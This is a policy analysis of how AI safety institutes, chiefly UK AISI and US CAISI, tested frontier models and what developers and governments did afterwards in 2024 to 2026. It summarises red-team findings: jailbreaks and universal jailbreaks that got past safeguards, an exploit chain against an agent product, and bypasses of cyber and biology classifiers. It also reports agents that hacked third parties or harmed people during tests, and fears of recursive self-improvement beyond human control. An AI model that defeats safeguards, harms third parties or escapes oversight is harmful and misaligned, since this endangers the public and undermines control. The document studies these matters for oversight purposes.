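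The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. The countries include China, India and Brazil, which do not belong to the network.

More than 100 experts contributed to the AI report, and they had full discretion over its content. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. A government that dislikes a finding can therefore object to it but cannot block it. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them more of a stake in the wording but also a chance to weaken it. The AI report can publish disagreements instead of negotiating them away, and its interim edition of May 2024 described areas where experts disagreed.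 But a country's place on the report's panel is weak evidence that its government accepts the conclusions.

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. It found that AI was improving faster than many experts had expected, that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that risk management methods were improving but still insufficient. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a response by the think tank BISI, called the 220-page document the most comprehensive international scientific assessment of the subject so far. The United States, home to most leading developers, had backed the first edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. China had a nominee on the report's panel.

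A long review also goes out of date quickly. This one appeared two months before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke the trend in AISI's cyber tests. It is still useful for settled questions and for officials new to the subject, but a minister deciding how to respond to a particular model would need something more recent.

### Cooperation without obligations

The network has done little joint work on the newest models. It has mostly tested open models, which anyone can download, and Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. AISI and the American centre are the only members with a well-documented record of testing leading models before release, and AISI temporarily lost some of its pre-release access in 2026. The other members depend largely on what those two choose to share.

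Governments tend to do more sensitive work in pairs. AISI and CAISI released their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, the same day that AISI announced the network's guide to automated testing. In June, AISI also published a joint statement on advanced AI with Germany, which is not a member of the network. Two governments can agree more easily than ten on who may see a dangerous result, but working in pairs leaves out the members with the least capacity of their own, such as Kenya.

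The United States is still part of the network, but its role has changed. It chaired the network at its launch, then took no part in the third joint test, although the cyber testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark. It hosted the San Diego meeting at which Britain became coordinator. The 2026 guide draws heavily on NIST's draft, so American scientists still have considerable influence over the methods. However, the stated purpose of American participation is now different. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will keep advocating for American interests.

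China seems unlikely to join the network soon. The institutes can still download and test Chinese open models, but they have no agreed way to examine an unreleased Chinese model or to exchange findings with Chinese testers after an accident. The International AI Safety Report draws on Chinese expertise, but its panel reviews research and does not run tests.

Members don't have to follow the network's methods or act on its findings. If a joint test showed that a model's safeguards failed in Korean, South Korea's institute could tell the developer and warn its own government, but the network could not require either to act. This probably made it easier for ten governments with different laws to join, and for the network to survive the change of administration in Washington.

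## What developers changed after government testing

When an institute finds a fault in a model, the developer can fix that specific fault, strengthen its safeguards before release, or delay, limit or cancel the release. Developers have published detailed accounts of fixes and stronger safeguards, but there appears to be no public case in which an institute's finding alone led a developer to delay, limit or cancel a release.

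Most of this evidence comes from the developers, who know best what they changed but also benefit from looking responsive. When NIST announced in 2025 that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, it referred readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for details.

### The joint reports of late 2024

AISI and US AISI published their first joint report on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model it covered, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that US AISI got past the safeguards it tested with most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried. AISI also used private jailbreaks and found that it could routinely get round the safeguards it tested. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release, but their summary doesn't mention any fixes.

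The model's abilities gave little reason to stop it. It solved 32.5% of 40 public cyber challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In biology it mostly scored well below human experts, although it sometimes beat them once US AISI gave it specialist software. The institutes added that other AI systems had similarly weak safeguards, and that a safeguards test alone could not determine a model's risks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was more critical and wrote that the results revealed "significant shortcomings". Both assessments are reasonable, since weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't do much harm, but the next model may be more capable.

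The second report, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, appeared on 18 December, 13 days after the model's release. The institutes tested o1's cyber, biology and software skills but not its safeguards. The model solved 45% of the same 40 cyber challenges, including three cryptography problems that no comparison model solved. It scored 36% on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, while the best comparison model scored 46%. It also had trouble using its tools, so the institutes warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

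OpenAI mentioned in its system card for o1 that the two governments' institutes had tested the model, but it left out the results.

### Faults found and repaired

The clearest repair followed CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in July 2025. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

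CAISI first thought the other protections in OpenAI's product made the flaws useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

This is unusually good evidence that government testing changed a product. CAISI demonstrated a specific attack that OpenAI had not known about, and the fix followed directly. However, CAISI had attacked the version customers were already using. Its early access had mainly helped its staff understand how the product worked. OpenAI did not say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix.

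Anthropic repaired its classifiers for dangerous content. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them individually.

The institutes developed a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different forbidden requests, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness behind it. A redesign is more useful than a patch, because an attacker can often get round a patch by changing a few details. Anthropic said in its account that it was still using another recent universal jailbreak to improve its defences.

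### Safeguards strengthened before release

AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI looked for ways past a prototype, OpenAI changed it, and AISI tried again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and in response OpenAI fixed faults in the product, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some classifiers.

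OpenAI reported that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary attacker who triggered that many would probably be banned before finishing. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI and had shown it the monitoring system's reasoning, so some of the weaknesses AISI found would have been much harder for a criminal to discover. The number of repairs is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the product became.

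UK AISI's own publications support the general account. The institute said this testing was meant to help developers strengthen their systems as well as inform governments. Beaumont wrote that the biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has not published the individual reports, so outsiders can't judge how serious most of them were.

AISI had less success in strengthening the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6, the family of models OpenAI released broadly in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. It often developed them within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each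 jailbreak AISI had reported, and then released the models. It acknowledged that AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI's internal tests show why blocking a known attack proves little. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the best one let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 10% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark. OpenAI then made changes that cut this to zero, but only for that attack. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught about 95% of the dangerous biology cases and 81% of the cyber ones, so the share it missed was almost four times as large in cyber.

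AISI's contribution is hard to separate from that of others. Four private organisations also spent more than a month looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it dealt with everything they found before launch. The company estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but did not say how much of this improvement came from government testing.

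Safeguards are even harder to trace to particular findings about a model's abilities. AISI told OpenAI before GPT-5.5's release that the model might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside them. OpenAI added protections against large-scale searches for software flaws because of the model's greater cyber ability, but its own tests and those of CAISI and Irregular also showed that ability. AISI's finding did not move the model into OpenAI's "Critical" category, which requires successful attacks on well-defended targets.

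Anthropic's Mythos models raise the same difficulty. Ticong reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in an Anthropic simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's July incident may have prompted some of this improvement, but much of the training responsible may have come earlier. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only five weeks after AISI discovered the incident and had not finished reviewing AISI's records by then.

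### What the 40-fold figure measures

The 40-fold figure in AISI's Trends Report comes from tests of two systems' safeguards against biological misuse. An expert defeated one system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but had to develop a new attack to defeat the other's, which took more than seven hours. At least one developer had clearly become better at defending a model, but the comparison doesn't show that government testing caused the improvement.

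AISI did not name the systems, so readers can't tell whether one company made both or whether AISI had helped to test earlier versions. If different companies made them, much of the gap could reflect how much effort each put into safeguards. AISI found very large differences even between recent models, and attributed them mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards and which models they chose to give the best ones.

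Companies were making several changes at the same time. AISI credits new forms of safety training, additional monitoring while a model answers, and greater effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Government testers helped search for jailbreaks, but so did company staff and private testers. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its 2025 biological safeguards in three other campaigns.

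The number of hours depends on the tester as well as the safeguard. AISI's experts may have become faster with practice, in which case the 40-fold figure would understate the improvement. Luck may also have affected either result, and two tests are too few to estimate how much.

Safeguards improved most in biology, where AISI worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits the idea that testing helps, but the companies were investing heavily in biological safeguards anyway. AISI also points out that requests with few legitimate uses may be easier to block, since refusing them annoys few customers. A more convincing study would follow one company's models over time and compare the kinds of request AISI had tested with those it had not.

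### Whether a finding has stopped a release

Three releases in 2026 came with unusual limits, but the publicly stated reason in each case was something other than an institute's finding.

| Model | What happened | Who decided | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defensive cyber work | Anthropic | A large increase in the model's capabilities |
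| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspended both on 12 June, three days after launch | US government, through export controls | A method that Amazon researchers had found of getting past Fable 5's safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request | The government's request |

Anthropic explained its decision on Mythos Preview in the model's system card and described the choice as its own, though AISI's tests of the model may have influenced the company. OpenAI said it limited the preview of GPT-5.6 in response to a government request, but did not attribute that request to a test by CAISI or AISI.

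The suspension of Fable 5 was the closest a test result came to stopping a release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the suspension as the administration's first order restricting access to a company's model. However, Amazon researchers did the work that prompted the order, and the model was already on sale.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, CAISI's evidence supported putting the model back on sale.

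Developers have also released models after an institute reported serious weaknesses. Anthropic did so with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 after blocking the specific jailbreaks. InfoQ (2026) reports a less clear-cut case at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic said outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, which pays people to report faults, without finding a universal jailbreak. It also said AISI had made progress towards one in early testing. Three weeks later, Anthropic said nobody had yet found one.

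Some delays would not appear in the public record. A company could postpone a launch by a few days to finish fixing a problem and never announce the original date. A company might also have seen an institute's results and privately decided not to release a model. Testing may therefore have delayed a release, but these possibilities are not evidence that it did.

### Quiet repairs and public reassurance

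On one view, finding faults and getting them fixed is the most useful thing the institutes do. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this view, since customers were safer within a day, without waiting for a law or a public argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that testers find more through long collaborations than in a single test before launch, because they learn how a system works. UK AISI announced in July 2026 that it had extended this approach to the monitors that companies use internally to watch their AI agents.

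Critics can reply that a developer can advertise government testing and still make every important decision. OpenAI could mention the o1 tests without giving their results. Anthropic could quote CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards when, according to press reports, the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its own evaluations. A customer could easily mistake either statement for official approval, which neither institute gives.

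The GPT-5.6 system card is evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because a company interested only in a government's seal of approval would be unlikely to publish that AISI had broken its cyber safeguards in every round. But OpenAI decided for itself that its fixes were good enough for launch, even though AISI expected to find more jailbreaks.

The evidence that developers quietly repaired a fault is strong when the fault is specific, as it was in ChatGPT Agent. The evidence that a model's safeguards are now adequate is much weaker, because fixing a dozen weaknesses gives little indication of how many remain. AISI could help readers judge such claims without describing any attacks. For each model it tests, it could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer fixed, whether AISI tested the fixes and whether it expects to find more.

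## What governments decided after hearing from the institutes

OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report, so the fix is easy to link to the report. Government decisions are harder to trace, because a prime minister may hear from scientists, intelligence agencies, company executives and foreign leaders in the same week, and then quote whichever of them will best persuade an audience.

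Three questions help separate an institute's influence on a decision from coincidence. Did the institute's finding come before the decision? Did the decision-maker cite it? Would other causes have been enough to produce the decision without it?

Timing can rule out an institute's influence but can't prove it, because a government can't act on a result it hasn't seen. A citation is better evidence, but politicians also quote experts in support of plans they made months earlier, and a secret briefing can change a minister's mind without being mentioned in a speech. Working out whether other causes would have produced the same decision always takes judgement. This is easiest when the decision includes something that only the institute's evidence would explain.

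The kind of decision that followed also matters. A government can make a speech and drop the subject a month later, but funding commits it for longer, and a law binds even people who disagree with it.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The best-documented British case is the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. Its main concern was the use of AI to build AI, which AISI explained in a primer the next day. Developers already use AI agents to write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. A more capable system can do more of this research, which can produce a still more capable system. When this loop runs with no human involvement, it is often called recursive self-improvement.

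*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes much of the letter. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They added that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

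The letter centred on the directors' belief, about which they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it was under way. It is awkward for a testing body to ask a government to act on expert judgement before the tests can settle the matter, but the directors may still be right. If progress did speed up suddenly, a minister who had waited for proof would have little time to respond.

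The evidence behind the letter was uneven. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the directors repeated AISI's estimates of how fast the length of cyber tasks was doubling, and said that the strongest models since February were improving faster still. These figures are relevant to AI research because it depends on programming, as hacking does, but a model that can break into a network can't necessarily design a better model. AISI must also rely largely on developers for evidence about how much AI speeds up their research, because the work happens inside their companies.

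AISI had better evidence that oversight was getting harder. It published its measurements on 2 December, three days after the date of the letter. The directors probably knew the results when they wrote the letter, but the MPs who heard Burnham quote it could not yet read them. The primer was more balanced about the speed of progress, acknowledging reasons it could slow down as well as accelerate.

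### What Burnham did on 30 November

The day after the letter's date, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other House of Commons committees. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain". This was much more faithful than the April letter to businesses, in which ministers had turned a finding about cyber tasks into one about AI's capabilities in general.

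*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office's press release for the hearing, dropped some of the letter's caution. It kept the idea that the world "could" be approaching AI that improves itself without human direction, but left out the directors' statement of their own uncertainty and quoted Burnham as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The letter was published the same afternoon at Burnham's request, so anyone could compare the two.

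Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet committee, a group of senior ministers that he will chair. And he said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants the members to agree on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, and governments and the public hear about the risks.
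- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office said that AISI would also publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami in December. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers that want independent evaluations of their models.

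Two of the guardrails closely resemble AISI's concerns. One is independent checking, which is AISI's own job. The other is quick reporting by developers, which would make governments less likely to learn of an acceleration too late. The resemblance is weak evidence that the institute helped to shape the list, because most lists of principles for AI include transparency and outside checks.

### Calls, a cyberattack and a plan from September

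Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November. He asked both what they were seeing in their research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. His office attributed his warning to his conversations with AISI and with the leaders of AI companies, but did not say which had influenced him more. The calls took place the day before the letter was dated, so they could have persuaded him before the letter did.

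Company leaders know more than AISI about what happens in their own laboratories. But they have products to sell and competitors they may want governments to restrain, so a prime minister who repeats their warnings invites suspicion. Even if Burnham had already made up his mind, AISI contributed by giving him a similar warning from his own scientists, which he could quote without appearing to speak for the industry.

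The week before the hearing, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham said the attack's "speed and nature" suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of cyber defences across government. He also told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had occurred in November than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott describes this as a count of attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. The count could have risen partly because victims had become better at recognising AI's involvement.

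The attack explains the investigation and the review, since any government that had lost part of its benefits system would have ordered them. It does less to explain why Burnham spent so much of the hearing on recursive self-improvement, because attackers can misuse AI whether or not it builds its own successor.

The G20 plan came before the letter. Burnham told reporters about it in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly in New York, and said that warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). There had been many such warnings. In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were raising the alarm, and that the resignation of one of them, Jacob Coxon, had drawn attention to AI safety.

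By 28 September a group of heads of state had issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded that governments must also press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*). Both human control and self-improvement were therefore subjects of international debate two months before AISI's directors wrote to Burnham.

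AISI influenced the September plan more through its reputation than through any finding. Burnham argued that the institute's expertise was part of why Britain could be an "honest broker" between the European Union, the United States and China. A government without its own testers would find that harder to argue.

The letter passes the tests of timing and citation, because it came before the announcements of 30 November and Burnham cited it prominently. It mostly fails the third test, because the G20 plan and the cyber reviews would have gone ahead without it. The letter is dated the day before the hearing, which suggests that the directors wrote it partly for that occasion, and a government is unlikely to have designed a Cabinet committee and a set of international principles overnight. The letter probably made the speech more urgent and gave it a firmer basis. AISI may have done more to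 persuade Burnham in private briefings over the preceding months, but the public can't examine those.

Burnham admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that summarised a Politico analysis on 4 December. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent the issue had become in his four months in office. Some of his more technically minded colleagues reportedly mocked the remark in WhatsApp messages, presumably because they had expected this to happen.

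### American resistance to the Manchester Compact

The compact has no agreed text yet, and the leaders' summit meant to adopt it is in November 2027. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. At the pace AISI has estimated, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in the year before the summit.

The United States is the most obvious obstacle. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House planned to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. President Trump posted the same month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In September, Burnham planned to tell Trump that Britain's approach would be measured, and he also announced that Britain was building an AI defence partnership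 with the United States (Stan, *'Rise to this moment'*, 2026).

The compact might survive American opposition if it is modest enough. Agreed technical standards for testing would not require a new oversight body, and Enikos reports that Britain's first task at the G20 will be to seek consensus on such standards. AISI started on this work on 12 October, when it published an initial list of areas where it wanted progress. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the list as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. But a compact limited to better measurement would do little about the danger the directors described, since nobody would have to slow down if the measurements were alarming.

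Politico compares Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown had an advantage because banks had already failed, whereas Burnham is asking governments to agree before a comparable disaster, on evidence that its authors call highly uncertain. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that his timetable could still change dramatically, given how much has happened in his first four months.

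### British money, plans and rules

British ministers had announced other measures earlier in the autumn. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans to use frontier models in the government's cyber defences and to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. The later Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Some of these measures are much firmer commitments than others.

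| Measure | What the government committed to | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI in government cyber defence | Extending two pilots that helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities | Nobody outside government |
| Response to incidents involving AI agents | Planning by AISI and the NCSC | Nobody outside government |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | Examining how it could work | Nobody so far |
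| Budget funding | £500 million across several purposes | Nobody outside government |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Passing the bill, and an amendment promising to review whether it should cover government services | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, once it is law |
| Manchester Compact | Seeking agreement by November 2027 | Nobody so far |

Only the cyber bill would create legal duties. Companies in its scope would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face tougher fines for inadequate security. The bill covers organisations that attackers might target, so training a powerful model would not by itself bring a developer within its scope. In October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill to deal with loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. By the end of November, the only amendment it had promised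 in the announcement of Burnham's measures concerned government services.

The October plans followed relevant evidence from AISI. The institute reported in August that agents in its own tests had taken harmful action against real people, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about that incident in September. But *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed between late July and early August that their systems had hacked third parties during testing. Those disclosures would have been reason enough to prepare for incidents involving agents. AISI's influence is clearer in the response plans, which it is helping to write.

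In the speech that accompanied the October plans, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister said that government should take "extraordinary predictions" from companies and their employees extremely seriously. He praised AISI and announced its work on standards, but he did not need its test results to make the case for action. He could only appeal to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, because the government had no law to stop them.

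The Budget also came before the November letter, so the letter can't have caused the extra £500 million. AISI's earlier cyber results and the growing number of attacks may have contributed. The prime minister's office gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how much will go to AISI, or whether the total includes the £120 million that the Treasury promised in October for AISI's work and for technical standards. Most of the purposes it listed concern defence against attacks, which a government could justify without any test of an unreleased model.

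The government extended the two cyber pilots because they had found faults in its own systems, and officials could check and repair each one. Officials can act on this kind of evidence more easily than on a capability score, because they know what to do next.

### Evidence without a law

British governments have also had evidence from AISI and not acted on it. In 2024 Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the new government said it would seek to legislate. Ministers then repeatedly delayed the bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had put it off to stay in step with the Trump administration.

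Before that delay, in November 2024, AISI and US AISI had reported that they could routinely defeat the safeguards they tested on a leading model. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and in spring 2026 it reported a jump in hacking ability. None of these findings led to an AI bill. In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but the legal changes his government announced the same day were still ideas to explore.

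Waiting to legislate can be reasonable. A test can show that a safeguard fails without showing which rule would improve it, and a detailed law might be out of date before Parliament passes it. AISI also avoided recommending policy in its main public report, so ministers could accept all of its findings and still decide against a bill.

Diplomacy probably mattered too. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that, days before Burnham took office in July, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies. This doesn't prove that American pressure stopped the bill. But most of the leading developers that such a law would cover are American, so a government wanting to avoid a quarrel with Washington had reason to delay it however strong AISI's evidence became.

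OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 even though AISI expected to find more ways past their cyber safeguards. The public record contains no attempt by British ministers to delay the release, and they had no legal power to do so.

### Executive Order 14409

In 2026 the American government moved further than Britain towards controlling the release of models, mainly through Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The government still described its system as voluntary.

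The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests for advanced cyber ability. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to that model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

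The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority to set the standards and to decide which models meet them. The Federation argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assess the standards independently. These centres already work with the security agencies and do not rely on money from developers. The Federation also wants NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none.

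Secrecy has some justification here. If the threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it, and foreign governments would learn what the NSA can detect. But a company that the government refuses to treat as a trusted partner has no published standard to appeal to. The government could explain who qualifies while keeping the tests secret.

A White House official said in early August that the testing framework was complete and had met the order's deadline (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not publish the framework, but released 132 pages of records after a freedom of information request and a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote in September that the records revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus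 (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The order came almost two months before most of the disclosures that rogue agents had broken into companies, so those incidents can't have caused the policy, though several reports covered them alongside the finished framework. The incidents may have influenced the framework's final details or made companies more willing to take part.

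Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate for a case where an institute's evidence influenced a government. In April Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners because of its capabilities, and AISI published its own evaluation the same month. By early May the administration was reportedly considering checks on new models before release. The Wall Street Journal's sources also named Mythos when describing the concerns behind the administration's new approach to testing. But Anthropic's decision to restrict the model would have alarmed many governments even without an official test.

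### White House control over releases

The administration soon became involved in who could use new models. Anthropic had chosen which partners received Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* summarises a July CNBC report that both companies would now need explicit government approval for their partner lists. CNBC cited two unnamed people.

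One of them said the approvals would run through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for information about software flaws. A model that finds flaws quickly is most useful to the companies whose software has them, so the office that collects reports of flaws may know who needs the model most. But that office would also gain the power to favour some companies over their competitors.

The White House disputed this. An official told CNBC that companies took part voluntarily and did not need the government's approval to release a model. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, since a company can agree to a request it feels unable to refuse. A developer that remembered the June block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government lifted only after weeks of negotiations, would probably submit its list of partners even if no law required it.

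David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried about the effect on competition. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on the day of CNBC's report and did well on at least one independent benchmark, he wrote that the rest of the world would not "play by our rules". Controls on American models don't stop attackers from downloading a Chinese one. They can still give defenders more time if the American models are more capable, and a week later the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 was less capable than its American rivals.

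### CAISI's part in the American decisions

CAISI was already testing unreleased models and sharing results with other agencies before the June order, so its findings could have reached the officials who drafted it. But no published CAISI result stands out as the reason for the order, and Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos Preview are enough to explain it.

CAISI's role in the Fable 5 dispute is a little clearer. Amazon's researchers prompted the suspension, but CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards supported the government's decision to restore access. However, that decision also followed negotiations and a new safeguard from Anthropic, and the public knows CAISI's view only through Anthropic, which benefited from it.

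The security agencies gained more from these decisions than CAISI did. The June order gave the NSA's director the final say over which models count as dangerous, and within days the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its results. Officials may have doubted the centre's work or thought it too sensitive to share. In Britain, the prime minister quoted his institute's directors to Parliament and had their letter published within a day of its date, so anyone could compare their advice with his decisions. CAISI has had no permanent director since July who could write such a letter, and its reports on unreleased models remain inside the government.

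## Whether testing bodies should have legal powers

Two launches in 2026 exposed different weaknesses in voluntary testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July although AISI expected to find more ways past its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access to the model. A legal right of access might have helped AISI test Mythos 5.1, but it would not have changed the GPT-5.6 launch, because AISI had already tested that model and no British body had the power to delay its release.

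### Four possible arrangements

Britain could keep voluntary testing, under which a developer decides both whether to share a model and what to do about the results.

Alternatively, Parliament could give AISI a right to test any model that a company wants to sell in Britain, though AISI would still only advise. The law could require companies to provide a version without safeguards and set a minimum testing period, so that AISI no longer had to fit its work into three days.

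A separate regulator could go further. With GPT-5.6, AISI would have sent its list of jailbreaks to the regulator as well as to OpenAI, and the regulator would have decided whether the fixes were good enough. Parliament could instead give both jobs to one body, so that the people who found the jailbreaks would also decide whether the model could launch.

### What the Commons committee wants

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth*, it concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that AISI would see a model before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a developer disagreed about a model's safety. A 2024 Commons report, summarised by wired-gov,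 had already raised concern that some developers were not letting AISI test their models before release.

The committee treated access, independent verification and the power to restrict or halt a model as separate gaps in British law, and made recommendations on each. It also found too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally before release. A right to test products before sale would miss a model that a developer used internally for months to build the next one. AISI's directors raised this concern in their letter to the prime minister. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers, whose evidence would make legal powers more useful by helping officials work out which documents to demand.

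*Guardrails for growth* proposes keeping AISI separate from regulation. The committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and the ability to attract talented people that AISI has relied on to do its work. It also regards the choice of which risks to accept as a political one that should be made by a government answerable to Parliament.

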